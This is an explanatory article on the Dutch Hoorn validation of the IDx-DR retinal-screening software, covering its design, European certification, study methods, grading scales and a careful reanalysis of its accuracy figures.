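# The Hoorn Diabetes Care System validation of IDx-DR in the Netherlands

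## IDx-DR and its use in Europe before US authorization

IDx-DR is software that analyses photographs of the retina and determines, without a clinician reading them, whether a person with diabetes should see an eye doctor. The Hoorn study tested it on people with type 2 diabetes in the Hoorn Diabetes Care System, a regional diabetes care programme in the Netherlands. In *Validation of automated screening for referable diabetic retinopathy with the IDx-DR device*, van der Heijden, Abramoff and colleagues (2018) compared the software's output with the judgement of three retinal specialists. They reported that it found 91% of the people who needed referral according to one grading scale and 68% according to another, and concluded that it could be used in primary care.

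### Diabetic retinopathy and screening by photograph

Diabetic retinopathy is damage that diabetes causes to the blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. The first visible signs are usually microaneurysms, tiny bulges in the vessel walls. Later the vessels bleed and leak fatty deposits (exudates), and in the most advanced (proliferative) stage fragile new vessels grow. People can also develop macular oedema, in which fluid swells the macula, the area that provides sharp central vision. Many people notice no symptoms until their sight is at risk.

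Doctors grade diabetic retinopathy as none, mild, moderate, severe or proliferative, and two thresholds matter for screening. Referable diabetic retinopathy is disease serious enough to send the patient to an eye doctor, generally anything worse than mild, or macular oedema. Vision-threatening diabetic retinopathy covers only the severe and proliferative grades and macular oedema. The exact referral threshold depends on the grading scale, which is why IDx-DR had two such different sensitivities in Hoorn.

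Treatment works best early, so people with diabetes need regular checks while they still see well. Cameras make this practical because staff in an outpatient clinic can photograph the retina without touching the eye, and somebody else can read the pictures later. According to *Artificial Intelligence Software for Diabetic Eye Screening* (2023), a nationwide programme of this kind in the United Kingdom stopped retinopathy from being the leading cause of blindness certification. Reading the photographs is the expensive part. Tufail, Rudisill and colleagues studied a London screening programme in *Automated Diabetic Retinopathy Image Assessment Software*. There, a first grader looked at every patient's photographs, a second reviewed all those with any sign of disease, and a third settled disagreements. The programme employed 18 graders, some part-time, for about 20,000 patients a year.

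In the Netherlands, ophthalmologists, optometrists and other graders do this work, according to Richtlijnendatabase's *Geautomatiseerde screening middels AI* (2023), a module of the national clinical guideline on diabetic retinopathy. Software that only separates referable from non-referable disease cannot support all the decisions the module describes. A patient with no retinopathy at one or two consecutive screenings can wait two or three years for the next one. A patient with mild disease in one eye is photographed again after a year, and a patient with mild disease in both eyes sees an ophthalmologist.

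### Measures of accuracy

Four related figures describe how well a screening test performs. In an invented example, 100 people are screened and ten of them have referable retinopathy. The test flags nine of those ten, along with nine of the 90 people without the condition.

Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom the test flags, here nine out of ten, or 90%. Specificity is the share of people without the condition whom the test clears, here 81 out of 90, also 90%. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of people flagged and referred who have the condition, here nine out of 18, or 50%. The negative predictive value (NPV) is the share of cleared people who do not have it, here 81 out of 82, or about 99%.

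Predictive values depend on how common the disease is. If 1,000 people come and still only ten have referable retinopathy, the same test flags nine of them along with 99 healthy people, and the PPV drops to 8%. When few of the people screened have the disease, most positive results will therefore be false alarms, and a high NPV is easy to achieve because nearly everyone is healthy. A false alarm leads to an appointment with an eye doctor, who can correct the error, whereas a patient whose disease is missed goes home reassured until the next screening.

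All four figures depend on the reference standard, which is the diagnosis that the researchers treat as correct, and on the manufacturer's cut-off between "flag" and "clear". Researchers often also report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC), which measures how well a test ranks ill people above healthy people across all possible cut-offs. An AUC of 0.5 means the ranking is no better than chance, and 1 means it is perfect.

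The European manual for version 2 of IDx-DR shows how much the cut-off affects the software's accuracy. IDx (2019) evaluated the software internally at two settings on the same examinations. The more sensitive setting detected all 261 cases of more-than-mild retinopathy but wrongly flagged 474 of the 2,555 patients with mild disease or none, a specificity of 81.4%. The other setting had a sensitivity of 96.2% and a specificity of 94.3%, so it missed about ten cases but raised some 330 fewer false alarms. Outsiders cannot check these figures because the company kept the full results on file, but tests of this kind generally involve the same trade-off between sensitivity and specificity.

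### The inventor and the software

Michael Abràmoff, a retina specialist at the University of Iowa, is an inventor of the technology. He founded IDx with a colleague, James Folk, and was its president when the product reached Europe. The university held patents used in the software and licensed them exclusively to IDx, according to the company's press release *IDx's Fully Automated Diagnostic Device Receives CE Certification* (2013). Abràmoff was also the second of six authors on the Hoorn paper, so he helped test a device in which he had a commercial interest and whose methods were tied to his scientific reputation. IDx funded the study, according to the evidence table in Richtlijnendatabase.

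*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018), which reports the trial behind the US authorization, gives the fullest account of how the software works. The version used in Hoorn may have differed in some details, but descriptions of the two versions show the same general design.

An operator first takes two photographs of each eye, one centred on the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye, and the other on the fovea, the middle of the macula. An image quality algorithm then uses separate detectors to check whether the photographs cover the right area of retina and to assess focus, colour balance and exposure. Within seconds, the software shows whether the photographs are usable. If they are not, it indicates whether the field of view or the image quality is at fault, and the operator can try again, after widening the pupils with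 drops if necessary.

Photographs that pass go to the diagnostic algorithm, which has a separate detector for each kind of lesion that marks the disease, including microaneurysms, haemorrhages and exudates. Most of these detectors are convolutional neural networks, programs that learn to recognise visual patterns from labelled examples. The developers trained them on more than a million small patches cut from retinal photographs. The microaneurysm detector instead uses a bank of filters at several scales. Abràmoff and colleagues argue that this design makes the software less sensitive to small disturbances in an image. They also argue that it should carry less risk of ethnic or racial bias, because clinicians have known the lesions it detects for over a century. Both claims are inferences from the design, and only tests on patients can show whether they are true.

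A second, separately trained algorithm combines the detectors' findings into one result. According to Richtlijnendatabase, it is a random forest, a method that combines the predictions of many simple decision trees. The European manual lists three possible results: vision-threatening retinopathy, moderate retinopathy, and negative, which includes mild disease. Some regions could order an extra output for mild disease. According to the manual, users should refer the patient if the software cannot produce a result after repeated attempts. The US version has only two possible results, according to Retinal Physician's *FDA approves first AI device to detect diabetic retinopathy*.

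IDx-DR gives one result per patient rather than one per eye. In *Comparison of early diabetic retinopathy staging in asymptomatic patients*, a Viennese study of version 2.2, the single result for all four photographs represented the worse eye. This is awkward for Dutch users because the national rule treats mild disease in one eye differently from mild disease in both.

### Versions, and the laboratory result of 2016

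The name IDx-DR covers several generations of software. In 2013 the company described a product that ran photographs through a series of image filters, tallied the measurements and compared them with a disease index. That description does not mention neural networks. By 2016 the developers had added them, and their paper from that year, *Improved Automated Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy on a Publicly Available Dataset* (Abràmoff, Lou and colleagues), attributes the improvement to deep learning, the general term for training such networks.

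Sources label the later versions of IDx-DR inconsistently. Van der Heijden and colleagues call the device they tested IDx-DR 2.0. Richtlijnendatabase lists the same study under X2.1, the label it also gives to the software in the 2016 paper, and uses EU-2.1 for a different Dutch study, published by Verbraak and colleagues in 2019. Its summary of results, however, puts both Dutch studies and the US trial under X2.1. These labels don't establish whether 2.0 and X2.1 were the same program or two slightly different ones, so results from one study are best applied to another on the assumption that the versions are closely related but not necessarily identical.

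The 2016 result set expectations for the software. The developers tested it on Messidor-2, a public collection of 1,748 photographs from 874 people at three French ophthalmology departments, and used the consensus of three American retinal specialists as the reference standard. For referable retinopathy, sensitivity was 96.8% (95% confidence interval 93.3 to 98.8), specificity was 87.0% (84.2 to 89.4) and the AUC was 0.980. A confidence interval is the range of true values reasonably compatible with the sample. At least three of the paper's authors, including Abràmoff, held positions at IDx.

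Several features of this test made it easier than screening. The collection holds one photograph per eye, but the device works with two, so the researchers duplicated the images to make the software run. The specialists judged the same flat photographs as the software, so neither was marked down for missing disease that the photographs could not show. Abràmoff and colleagues cite this, along with less experienced photographers and less selection of patients, to explain why an "almost identical" system was less sensitive in their later trial in primary care. The Dutch guideline says more generally that developers often remove poor photographs from their test collections, while a clinic has to deal with every photograph it takes. The Messidor-2 figures are best read as what the software could do with good images and a reference standard based on those same images.

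### On the European market from 2013

IDx announced on 6 May 2013 that IDx-DR had received the CE mark as a class IIa medical device. The mark allowed the company to sell it throughout the European Economic Area, then 31 countries. The company's chief executive, Gary Seamans, called the product a "doc in a box". Abràmoff spoke of replacing the specialist's yearly eye examination with software-based triage in the offices of family doctors and optometrists. The company stated that its algorithms consistently outperformed trained physicians.

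The mark was weaker evidence than those statements. It was governed by the Medical Device Directive, which sorted devices into four risk classes, I, IIa, IIb and III. Manufacturers of most class I devices could declare conformity themselves. For class IIa, an independent certifier, called a notified body, also had to examine the manufacturer's quality system or production. The manufacturer had to compile technical documentation and a clinical evaluation, but the evaluation could use existing data instead of a new trial among the patients who would use the device. The European Union has since replaced the directive with the stricter Medical Device Regulation. In 2023 Richtlijnendatabase recommended that clinics choose a system certified under the new regulation, and noted that IDx-DR still held its certificate under the old directive.

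IDx described the device's intended use most clearly in later documents. The manual for version 2, which the company first issued in August 2018, gives the purpose as detecting diabetic retinopathy in adults with diabetes from colour photographs of the retina. It excludes people with lasting vision loss, blurred vision or floaters, people already diagnosed with macular oedema or with severe or proliferative retinopathy, and anyone who has had laser treatment, eye injections or retinal surgery. It also warns that the software does not detect glaucoma or any other eye disease. *Indications for Use*, an undated page for European customers published under the company's present name, Digital Diagnostics, repeats the exclusions but limits use to adults who have never been diagnosed with diabetic retinopathy. This rules out patients with known mild disease, whom the manual allows. Under either wording,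 the device is for finding new disease in people without symptoms, so a study that includes patients with known advanced retinopathy tests it outside its intended use.

A year after the European introduction, the company obtained a CE mark for version 1.3, which moved the analysis from a computer in the clinic to a remote server. According to the trade news site NS Medical Devices, Seamans described the technology as "now available for scaled deployment", but there is little evidence of routine use in these years. The company gave no count of clinics or patients in its two announcements. Van der Heijden and colleagues describe the device in Hoorn as part of the clinical workflow, which shows that it could run there, though in a validation study. As late as 2023, the Dutch guideline counted only one study of any such system in everyday screening, and that study tested a competitor, EyeArt,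 in England. It remains undocumented whether European doctors referred patients based on IDx-DR alone before the US Food and Drug Administration authorized it in April 2018.

Claims that IDx-DR was ready for use preceded the published evidence from Dutch patients. In 2015 researchers presented preliminary results in Turin, at a meeting of the eye complications group of the European Association for the Study of Diabetes. In 627 patients, the software had a sensitivity of 87% and a specificity of 89% against three independent retinal experts, according to *DR screening software performs well in clinical tests* (2015), a report in the British optometry magazine OT. Abràmoff told the magazine that "IDx-DR is ready for use" and that many scientific studies had shown it to be safe. The principal investigator, Giel Nijpels of the VU University Medical Centre in Amsterdam, said he was convinced that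 automated detection was safe and cost-effective.

Nijpels was also the last-named author of the Hoorn paper, and both studies used three experts, so the Turin figures may be early results from the Hoorn study, but this is not known. OT did not report where the 627 patients came from, which version of the software was used or which grading scale the experts used. The number of patients matches neither the 1,415 people in the Hoorn study nor the 898 whose photographs were good enough to analyse, and the accuracy figures do not match the final ones on either scale. The 87% sensitivity is hard to interpret without knowing the scale, because sensitivity in the Hoorn study differed widely between the two scales.

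An independent comparison could have filled some of the gap. Tufail and colleagues, who ran a study at Homerton University Hospital in London, looked for automated systems that had a CE mark or had applied for one by around mid-2013. They found three, including IDx-DR, and all three manufacturers agreed to take part. IDx then withdrew, "citing commercial reasons", which the Dutch guideline repeats in its discussion of costs. EyeArt joined, and the researchers ran all three systems themselves on photographs, including poor ones, from 20,258 consecutive patients. The vendors had no access to their software during this work.

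In the results, published in 2017, EyeArt detected 93.8% of referable cases (a group that here included unreadable photographs) but also flagged 80% of patients without retinopathy. Retmarker detected 85.0% of referable cases and flagged 48% of patients without retinopathy. The third system, iGradingM, also met the CE standard, but it classed every patient as diseased or unreadable, apparently because it could not process photographs centred on the optic disc. IDx's withdrawal is not evidence that its software would have done badly, but it left IDx-DR without a result from the same patients and graders as its competitors.

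## How the study was carried out

Before comparing the software with the specialists, the researchers decided whom to include, how to photograph them, which photographs to keep and what to count as disease. The accuracy figures from Hoorn depend on these decisions.

### Patients in routine care

Van der Heijden and colleagues included 1,415 Hoorn Diabetes Care System patients with type 2 diabetes. Their mean age was 65 and 56% were men, according to Richtlijnendatabase. The guideline's reviewers judged that the researchers had enrolled a consecutive or random sample and avoided a case-control design, in which people with known disease and healthy people are recruited separately. Such studies tend to exaggerate a test's accuracy because clear-cut cases are easier to tell apart than the patients who come to a clinic.

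A sample from routine care has about the same mix of healthy and diseased people as a screening programme, so its predictive values are relevant to practice. However, it contains few cases. Among the participants who could be analysed, the specialists found referable retinopathy in 22 on the EURODIAB scale and 73 on the International Clinical Diabetic Retinopathy (ICDR) scale. With only 22 cases, each missed patient lowers the sensitivity by four or five percentage points. The US trial recruited people who were more likely to have the disease, and 23.8% of its participants had more-than-mild retinopathy. This gives a more precise estimate of sensitivity, but the proportion of people with the disease is higher than in an ordinary clinic.

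It is unclear whether the Hoorn researchers excluded people with known retinopathy or earlier laser treatment, who fall outside the manufacturer's intended use for the device. The guideline's reviewers recorded only that the reasons for exclusion were valid and transparent.

The dates of the photographs are also uncertain. If the preliminary results OT reported in August 2015 came from the same project, some of the photographs were more than two years old when the paper appeared online in November 2017.

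### Two photographs per eye, without routine dilation

Staff at the Hoorn centre took the two photographs of each eye that IDx-DR needs, each with a 45-degree field of view. According to Richtlijnendatabase, two fields are sufficient for screening. Researchers use seven fields when they want a fuller picture of the retina.

As in the laboratory test of 2016, the specialists graded the same photographs as the software. This allowed a direct comparison, but the study could not count lesions outside the two photographed fields as misses. Macular oedema poses a similar problem because a flat photograph does not directly show retinal thickness, so graders have to rely on indirect signs. According to Cleland, in *Comparing the International Clinical Diabetic Retinopathy (ICDR) severity scale*, these are exudates or apparent thickening within one disc diameter of the fovea. The US trial used stereoscopic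 photographs of a wider area and optical coherence tomography, a scan that measures retinal thickness, so its reference standard could reveal disease that was not visible in the software's images.

Staff did not routinely widen the pupils with drops. According to Public Health Wales' *Population screening for diabetic retinopathy without mydriasis* (2026), drops make the images clearer but can temporarily blur vision, so patients should not drive afterwards, which may discourage some people from attending. Skipping the drops therefore suits a programme that aims to screen everyone every year or two, although it also produces more unusable photographs.

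Some patients are more likely than others to be left without a result. *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR* covers 875 patients at a German diabetes hospital. Staff could not get an image through undilated pupils in 10.5% of them, and the software could not analyse 26.1%. Whether staff could take the photographs depended on the examiner and on the patient's pupil size, age and visual acuity. The people in Hoorn were on average 13 years older than the German patients, whose mean age was 52, so they were probably harder to photograph.

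### The 517 people left out

Both the experts and the software considered the photographs good enough for 898 of the 1,415 people (63.5%). The researchers left the other 517 out of the accuracy figures. The paper's abstract does not give separate numbers for those rejected by the software, by the experts or by both. The software therefore graded at least 63.5% of the people, and may have graded many more, because the experts alone may have rejected some of the 517.

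Two later studies reached similar figures in different ways. Grzybowski, Brona and colleagues (2022), in *Variability of Grading DR Screening Images among Non-Trained Retina Specialists*, started with 495 Polish patients and ended up with 335, or 68%, which is close to the Hoorn proportion. They lost 81 people whom the software rejected but at least one specialist could grade, 71 whom the software graded but whose photographs at least one specialist considered inadequate, and eight whom neither the software nor any specialist could grade. The software had thus produced a result for 406 people, or 82%. In *Customizing AI‐based screening with real‐world data* (2025), the limit came from the software's requirements. Of 1,716 patients, 133 lacked the four photographs it needs and it could not analyse those of another 438, which left 66.7%. The Hoorn figure is compatible with either pattern.

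The 63.5% figure also depends on whether photographers could retake poor photographs. It is unclear whether staff in Hoorn saw the software's quality warnings while the patient was still there or whether the software graded photographs they had already taken. In the US trial, where staff could repeat photographs and use dilating drops, the software reached a result in 96.1% of patients, and about 23% of patients needed the drops. A clinic that did the same could probably get results for more than 63.5% of patients.

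Excluding poor photographs can make a test look more accurate than it is. Cataract and bleeding inside the eye both cloud the image, and bleeding can be a sign of advanced retinopathy, so disease may be more common in the excluded group. Even if referable retinopathy were equally common among the 517 people excluded, about 13 of them would have it on the EURODIAB scale and 42 on the ICDR scale. Digital Diagnostics instructs clinics to refer everyone without a result, which catches these cases but lowers the specificity of the whole programme because many healthy people are referred too. If a clinic sends everyone without a result home instead, it misses these cases and the programme's sensitivity falls.

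The study excluded people whose photographs the software accepted but the experts did not. In practice, these people would receive a result based on images that a specialist did not trust, and a study that excludes them cannot show how often such results are wrong. Richtlijnendatabase counts Hoorn among the nine of its 16 individual studies that used only good photographs and were therefore less representative of a typical clinic.

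### The two grading scales

The specialists graded the photographs on two scales, ICDR and EURODIAB. According to Grzybowski and colleagues, a group of 31 retina specialists, epidemiologists and endocrinologists developed the ICDR scale, first published in 2003. They wanted a simpler version of the scale from the Early Treatment Diabetic Retinopathy Study (ETDRS), which requires graders to compare each kind of lesion with standard photographs. GPnotebook, a reference site for family doctors, describes the ETDRS scale as too complex for routine clinical use. The EURODIAB scale comes from a European study of diabetes complications. Its protocol uses one photograph centred on the macula and one on the disc, as the Hoorn study did.

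The table places the grades next to each other by name. Grades in the same row do not necessarily cover the same lesions.

| ICDR grade | Signs on the ICDR scale | EURODIAB grade |
|---|---|---|
| No apparent retinopathy | No abnormalities | 0: none |
| Mild non-proliferative | Microaneurysms only | 1: minimal non-proliferative |
| Moderate non-proliferative | More than microaneurysms, less than severe | 2: moderate non-proliferative |
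| Severe non-proliferative | More than 20 haemorrhages in each quadrant, beaded veins in two quadrants, or prominent abnormal small vessels in one | 3: severe non-proliferative |
| No separate grade | Laser scars | 4: photocoagulated (laser-treated) |
| Proliferative | New vessels, or bleeding into or in front of the vitreous gel | 5: proliferative |

The abstract reports results for referable and vision-threatening retinopathy without defining either term. On the ICDR scale, referable disease usually starts at moderate retinopathy (grade 2) and vision-threatening disease at severe retinopathy (grade 3). Neither the abstract nor the guideline gives the cut-offs on the EURODIAB scale, so a reader cannot assume that referable disease also starts at grade 2 on that scale.

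The two scales seem to differ mainly over moderate disease. The guideline's confidence intervals for vision-threatening disease are consistent with about 13 cases on the ICDR scale and 14 on the EURODIAB scale. Subtracting these from the totals leaves about 60 people with referable but not vision-threatening disease on the ICDR scale and only eight on the EURODIAB scale. Macular oedema is unlikely to explain this gap, because it normally counts as vision-threatening and would have made the numbers of vision-threatening cases differ too.

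A plausible example is an eye with several microaneurysms and a few small haemorrhages, but nothing near the macula. It is moderate on the ICDR scale because it has more than microaneurysms, so the patient is referable. On a scale that requires more extensive bleeding for a moderate grade, the same eye would be graded minimal and the patient would return for the next screening. The English scale that the Dutch guideline follows has a similar effect, because its first grade covers mild disease and some disease that is moderate on the ICDR scale. The guideline's reviewers therefore note that IDx-DR has a slightly lower referral threshold than Dutch practice.

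The researchers used both scales, which showed how much the results depend on the definition of disease. Using two scales also creates a risk that researchers or readers will pick the more favourable one afterwards. The abstract gives both sets of results but does not name a primary scale.

### Agreement between the specialists

The three specialists graded independently. Richtlijnendatabase describes the final diagnosis as a consensus in one place and as an "adjudicated reference standard" in another. Both terms suggest the specialists resolved their differences by discussion, but the abstract does not explain the procedure.

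The way specialists settle disagreements about a grade can change who counts as ill. Under a majority rule, two specialists who overlook a tiny haemorrhage outvote the one who saw it, whereas in adjudication the graders look at the photograph again and discuss it. Grzybowski and colleagues combined the two methods. They accepted any grade on which two of three specialists agreed, and held a video meeting about the 28 eyes for which all three had chosen different grades. They cite earlier work by Krause and colleagues, in which discussing every disagreement usually left the grade within one step of the majority decision. When the grade changed, it tended to become more severe. If the Hoorn specialists discussed only some of their disagreements, a few patients whom the software appeared to flag wrongly may have had real disease.

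Van der Heijden and colleagues report that "specific agreement" between the specialists, which measures how often graders agree on a particular category, ranged from 40% to 61%. For two graders, it is twice the number of patients both put in the category, divided by the total number of times either used it. For example, if two specialists each find referable disease in ten of the same 100 patients but agree on only five, they have used the category 20 times and ten of those uses match, so the specific agreement is 50%. Their overall agreement is 90%, because they also agree on 85 patients without referable disease. Specific agreement is therefore more useful when most people are healthy.

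The three specialists all agreed on whether the disease was referable in 309 of the 335 Polish patients (92%). However, they all agreed on the grade for only two of the 36 patients whose final grade was worse than mild. These specialists had no special training in grading screening photographs, so they may have disagreed more than the panel in Hoorn did.

The abstract does not specify which grades or scale the 40% to 61% range covers. Even at the top of the range, when one specialist chose a given grade, another chose it only about three times in five. Richtlijnendatabase lists a sensitivity of 63% to 92% and a specificity of 99% to 100% for human graders detecting referable disease on the ICDR scale, measured against the adjudicated standard. These graders were probably the three specialists themselves, in which case the comparison favours them because their own opinions helped form the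 standard.

With so few cases, small errors by the panel can greatly affect the results. If the specialists wrongly called only 2% of the healthy people referable, that would add about 17 false cases, equal to nearly a quarter of the 73 on the ICDR scale. Each time the software correctly cleared one of these people, the study would count it as a missed case. Errors can also make the software look more accurate than it is, since the panel and the software might overlook the same faint lesion and the study would count that as a correct negative.

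### Funding, interests and risk of bias

Besides the funding from IDx, Richtlijnendatabase records a conflict of interest for one author, presumably Abràmoff. Two of his Dutch co-authors, van der Heijden and Frank Verbraak, later worked with IDx employees on a Spanish validation of the software. The company's involvement gave the researchers access to a commercial product, but also gave the funder a stake in choices such as the scale, the exclusions and the wording of the conclusion. Independent grading protects the individual diagnoses from that influence, but not the design choices.

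The guideline's reviewers rated the risk of bias as low for patient selection, the software test and the reference standard. They judged that the specialists graded without seeing the software's results, that the software ran without access to the specialists' grades, and that the threshold was fixed in advance. They rated the risk from patient flow as moderate because the researchers did not include every patient in the analysis.

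These ratings are a reasonable but rough starting point. The reviewers rated the Spanish study at low risk of bias for patient flow even though it left out 24% of examinations. They also considered the Hoorn reference standard likely to be correct without discussing how often the specialists disagreed. Their assessment of Hoorn is identical to that of the 2019 Dutch study, including a software version that the evidence table lists only for the 2019 study. The table also gives the prevalence of referable disease on the ICDR scale as 6%, although 73 of 898 people is 8.1%. It describes the specialists as US board-certified, in the same words it uses for the 2016 laboratory test. At least some of these details look like copying errors.

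### What was "real-world" about it

The patients were in ordinary care, and staff photographed their eyes with the standard two-field procedure, without routinely using pupil-dilating drops. This is a clear improvement on testing with a curated public collection. However, the photographs came from a dedicated diabetes centre, whose staff may have had more practice than an assistant in a family doctor's office.

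The software was part of the clinical workflow, which could mean that it ran alongside normal care or that doctors acted on its results. The abstract does not indicate that the software's output decided who saw an eye doctor. Richtlijnendatabase includes Hoorn among the studies that collected data prospectively in a clinical setting, but describes only the English study of EyeArt as "real-life". It also lowered its rating of the evidence for IDx-DR by one level because researchers had not tested the software within a predefined strategy, such as replacing human graders or filtering patients before a human looks at the photographs.

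The consequences of an error depend on how the software is used. If it replaces the graders, every false alarm leads to an appointment with an eye doctor. If a human checks its positive results first, many false alarms are caught before referral. Patients whom the software wrongly clears are sent home in both cases. The abstract concludes that automated grading can reduce the demand on ophthalmologists, but it gives no count of the appointments saved or added.

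## Results under the two grading scales

Van der Heijden and colleagues scored the software twice on the same 898 people, once against the specialists' EURODIAB grades and once against their ICDR grades. The table gives 95% confidence intervals in brackets. The figures for vision-threatening retinopathy come from the Dutch internists' association (NIV) guideline *Diabetische retinopathie* (2023), published by Richtlijnendatabase. The numbers of vision-threatening cases are estimates based on the width of the guideline's confidence intervals.

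| | Referable, EURODIAB | Referable, ICDR | Vision-threatening, EURODIAB | Vision-threatening, ICDR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People with the condition | 22 (2.4%) | 73 (8.1%) | about 14 | about 13 |
| Sensitivity | 91% (69 to 98) | 68% (56 to 79) | 64% (36 to 86) | 62% (32 to 85) |
| Specificity | 84% (81 to 86) | 86% (84 to 88) | 95% (93 to 96) | 95% (93 to 96) |
| PPV | 12% (8 to 18) | 30% (24 to 38) | – | – |
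| NPV | 100% (99 to 100) | 97% (95 to 98) | – | – |
| AUC | 0.94 (0.88 to 1.00) | 0.87 (0.83 to 0.92) | 0.91 (0.83 to 0.98) | 0.90 (0.82 to 0.98) |

For referable disease the sensitivities differ by 23 percentage points, although the photographs and the software were the same.

### The counts behind the percentages

The abstract gives only percentages, so the numbers of people below are estimates calculated from rounded figures.

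On the EURODIAB scale, the software found 20 of the 22 people with referable retinopathy and missed two, a sensitivity of 91%. Its specificity among the other 876 people was 84%, which means about 140 false alarms and about 160 people flagged in all. On the ICDR scale, it found 50 of 73 and missed 23, a sensitivity of 68%. Its specificity among the other 825 was 86%, which means about 115 false alarms and about 165 people flagged in all.

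The totals of people flagged are nearly equal because the software gave each person one result, which the researchers compared with two sets of labels. If the total was the same on both scales, only 164 fits all the rounded percentages. A total of 163 would give a PPV that rounds to 31% on the ICDR scale, and 165 would give a specificity that rounds to 83% on the EURODIAB scale.

| Reconstructed count | EURODIAB | ICDR |
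|---|---|---|
| Flagged, referable disease | 20 | 50 |
| Flagged, no referable disease | 144 | 114 |
| Cleared, referable disease | 2 | 23 |
| Cleared, no referable disease | 732 | 711 |
| Total flagged | 164 | 164 |

If everyone who was referable on the EURODIAB scale was also referable on the ICDR scale, another 51 people were referable only on the ICDR scale. The software flagged 30 of them and cleared 21. The 30 were false alarms on the EURODIAB scale but correct referrals on the ICDR scale, which is why the PPV rises from 12% to 30%. The 21 change from correct clearances to missed cases. The 68% sensitivity on the ICDR scale therefore combines 91% among the 22 people referable on both scales with 59% among the other 51.

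The assumption is probably nearly right but may not hold for everyone. For example, someone with old laser scars and no other lesions could be referable only on the EURODIAB scale. One or two such people would barely change the figures.

The difference between 91% and 59% is unlikely to be due to chance. If the software detected both groups equally well, fewer than one in 100 studies of this size would show a difference at least this large. The AUC is also lower on the ICDR scale, which means the software ranked the extra cases less clearly above the healthy people, so a badly chosen cut-off does not explain the difference either.

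### Milder disease or grading errors

The 51 extra people may have had milder disease that is harder to detect, or the specialists may have graded some of them wrongly.

The low threshold for a moderate grade on the ICDR scale supports the first explanation. Cleland compares it with the Scottish scale, which is more lenient. The Scottish scale puts eyes with a few haemorrhages in its lowest disease grade and gives a higher grade to eyes with at least four blot haemorrhages in one half of the retina. *Prediction models for development of retinopathy in people with type 2 diabetes*, another study of Hoorn patients, counted EURODIAB grade 2 and above as referable. If the validation study used the same cut-off, most of the 51 people had no more than "minimal" retinopathy on the EURODIAB scale but moderate retinopathy on the ICDR scale. Such eyes contain few lesions, which software can easily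 miss.

There are also good reasons to suspect grading errors. A small haemorrhage can look much like a microaneurysm, and on the ICDR scale that distinction alone can decide whether a patient is referable. The Hoorn specialists' specific agreement was 61% at best. In the Polish study, the three specialists' grades matched completely for only 110 of 335 patients, and Grzybowski and colleagues report that 98% of those 110 had no retinopathy. Specialists mostly agree about healthy eyes, so a scale that places more people just above the referral threshold creates more disputed cases.

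However, random errors cannot account for all 51. The software flagged 30 of these people (59%), but only 14% of those who were not referable on the ICDR scale. If the 51 had been healthy people with the wrong label, it would have flagged about seven, so most of the 30 must have had something visible in their photographs.

If the software detects genuine extra cases as well as it detects EURODIAB cases, and flags wrongly labelled people as often as others without referable disease, roughly 30 of the 51 are genuine and 21 are mistakes. If it is worse at detecting mild disease, which seems likely, more of the 51 are genuine. The 51 probably include both genuine cases and mistakes, but these figures cannot determine the proportions. A table showing each person's grade on both scales alongside the software's result would narrow the estimate considerably.

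If the 21 people whom the software cleared really had moderate retinopathy, the harm depends on how long they wait for their next eye photographs. The wait is usually a year in programmes that screen annually, but a Dutch patient whom the software placed in the no-retinopathy group could wait two or three years. NIV warns that none of the studies it reviewed measured how well such software distinguishes mild retinopathy from none.

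If many of the 21 were healthy, 68% understates the software's sensitivity. That would not make 91% correct, because the same specialists also produced the EURODIAB grades. A more reliable estimate would need a better reference standard, with more photographs per eye or a retinal scan.

### How little 22 cases can settle

Because there were so few referable cases on the EURODIAB scale, the confidence interval for sensitivity runs from 69% to 98%, so the software could miss almost a third of these cases or hardly any. The specificity estimate is much more certain. It is based on 876 people, and its interval is only five points wide.

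Researchers would need roughly 126 cases to estimate a sensitivity of about 91% to within five percentage points. If disease were as rare as it was on the EURODIAB scale, finding that many cases would require more than 5,000 people with usable photographs. Researchers would have to invite about 8,000 people if only 63.5% had usable photographs again.

### Predictive values when disease is rare

The NPV of 100% on the EURODIAB scale is rounded from 99.7%, as the software missed two people with referable disease. The NPV was high largely because few people had referable disease. On this scale, 97.6% did not have it, so a test that cleared everyone would have had an NPV of 97.6%. On the ICDR scale, clearing everyone would have given an NPV of 91.9%, and the software reached 96.9%.

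Before the test, the risk of having referable disease was about one in 41 on the EURODIAB scale and one in 12 on the ICDR scale. Among the 734 people the software cleared, the risk fell to about one in 367 on the EURODIAB scale and one in 32 on the ICDR scale.

The PPV is low and the NPV is high because few people in the study had referable disease. On the EURODIAB scale, the software wrongly flagged 144 of the 876 people without referable disease (about 16%) and correctly flagged 20 people with it, or about seven false alarms for every correct referral. If referable disease had been as common as in the US trial, the ICDR sensitivity and specificity from Hoorn would have given a PPV of about 61% instead of 30%.

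### Missing the severe label

The sensitivity for vision-threatening retinopathy was 64% on the EURODIAB scale and 62% on the ICDR scale. Low sensitivity is a concern because these patients have the most to lose, but these figures do not mean that the software left more than a third of them without a referral.

The software's two positive results, moderate and vision-threatening, both lead to a referral, but only a vision-threatening result counted as correct here. The confidence intervals are consistent with nine correct labels out of 14 on the EURODIAB scale and eight out of 13 on the ICDR scale, which would mean the software missed five people on each scale.

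Everyone with vision-threatening disease also has referable disease. On the EURODIAB scale, the software cleared only two of the 22 people with referable disease, so at least three of the five people whose vision-threatening disease it did not identify as such must have received the moderate result and a referral. It therefore referred at least 12 of the 14 people with vision-threatening disease, or 86%. The ICDR figures alone do not give a similar minimum, because the software cleared 23 people with referable disease on that scale. If largely the same people had vision-threatening disease on both scales, the share referred would be similar.

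A wrong label can still do harm. Digital Diagnostics says the output helps decide which patients need immediate referral, so someone with proliferative retinopathy who is labelled moderate may wait longer for an appointment. Sending home even two of 14 severe cases would be serious for a screening programme. The small number of cases makes the 64% estimate unreliable. NIV suggests that it may explain the result, but it could have raised the estimate as easily as lowered it.

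### The software against individual specialists

The specialists did not always match the final diagnosis either. NIV lists sensitivities of 63% to 92% for human graders on the ICDR scale. If these figures are for the three specialists, and they graded the same 898 people, the least sensitive specialist found about 46 of the 73 cases and the most sensitive about 67. The software found 50. With a specificity of 99% to 100%, each specialist would have raised at most about a dozen false alarms, while the software raised 114.

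On the same scale, the software's sensitivity was near the bottom of the specialists' range, and its specificity was clearly lower than theirs. The guideline's conclusion that the human graders were less sensitive than automated grading depends on comparing the specialists' ICDR figures with results such as the software's 91%, which comes from the EURODIAB scale.

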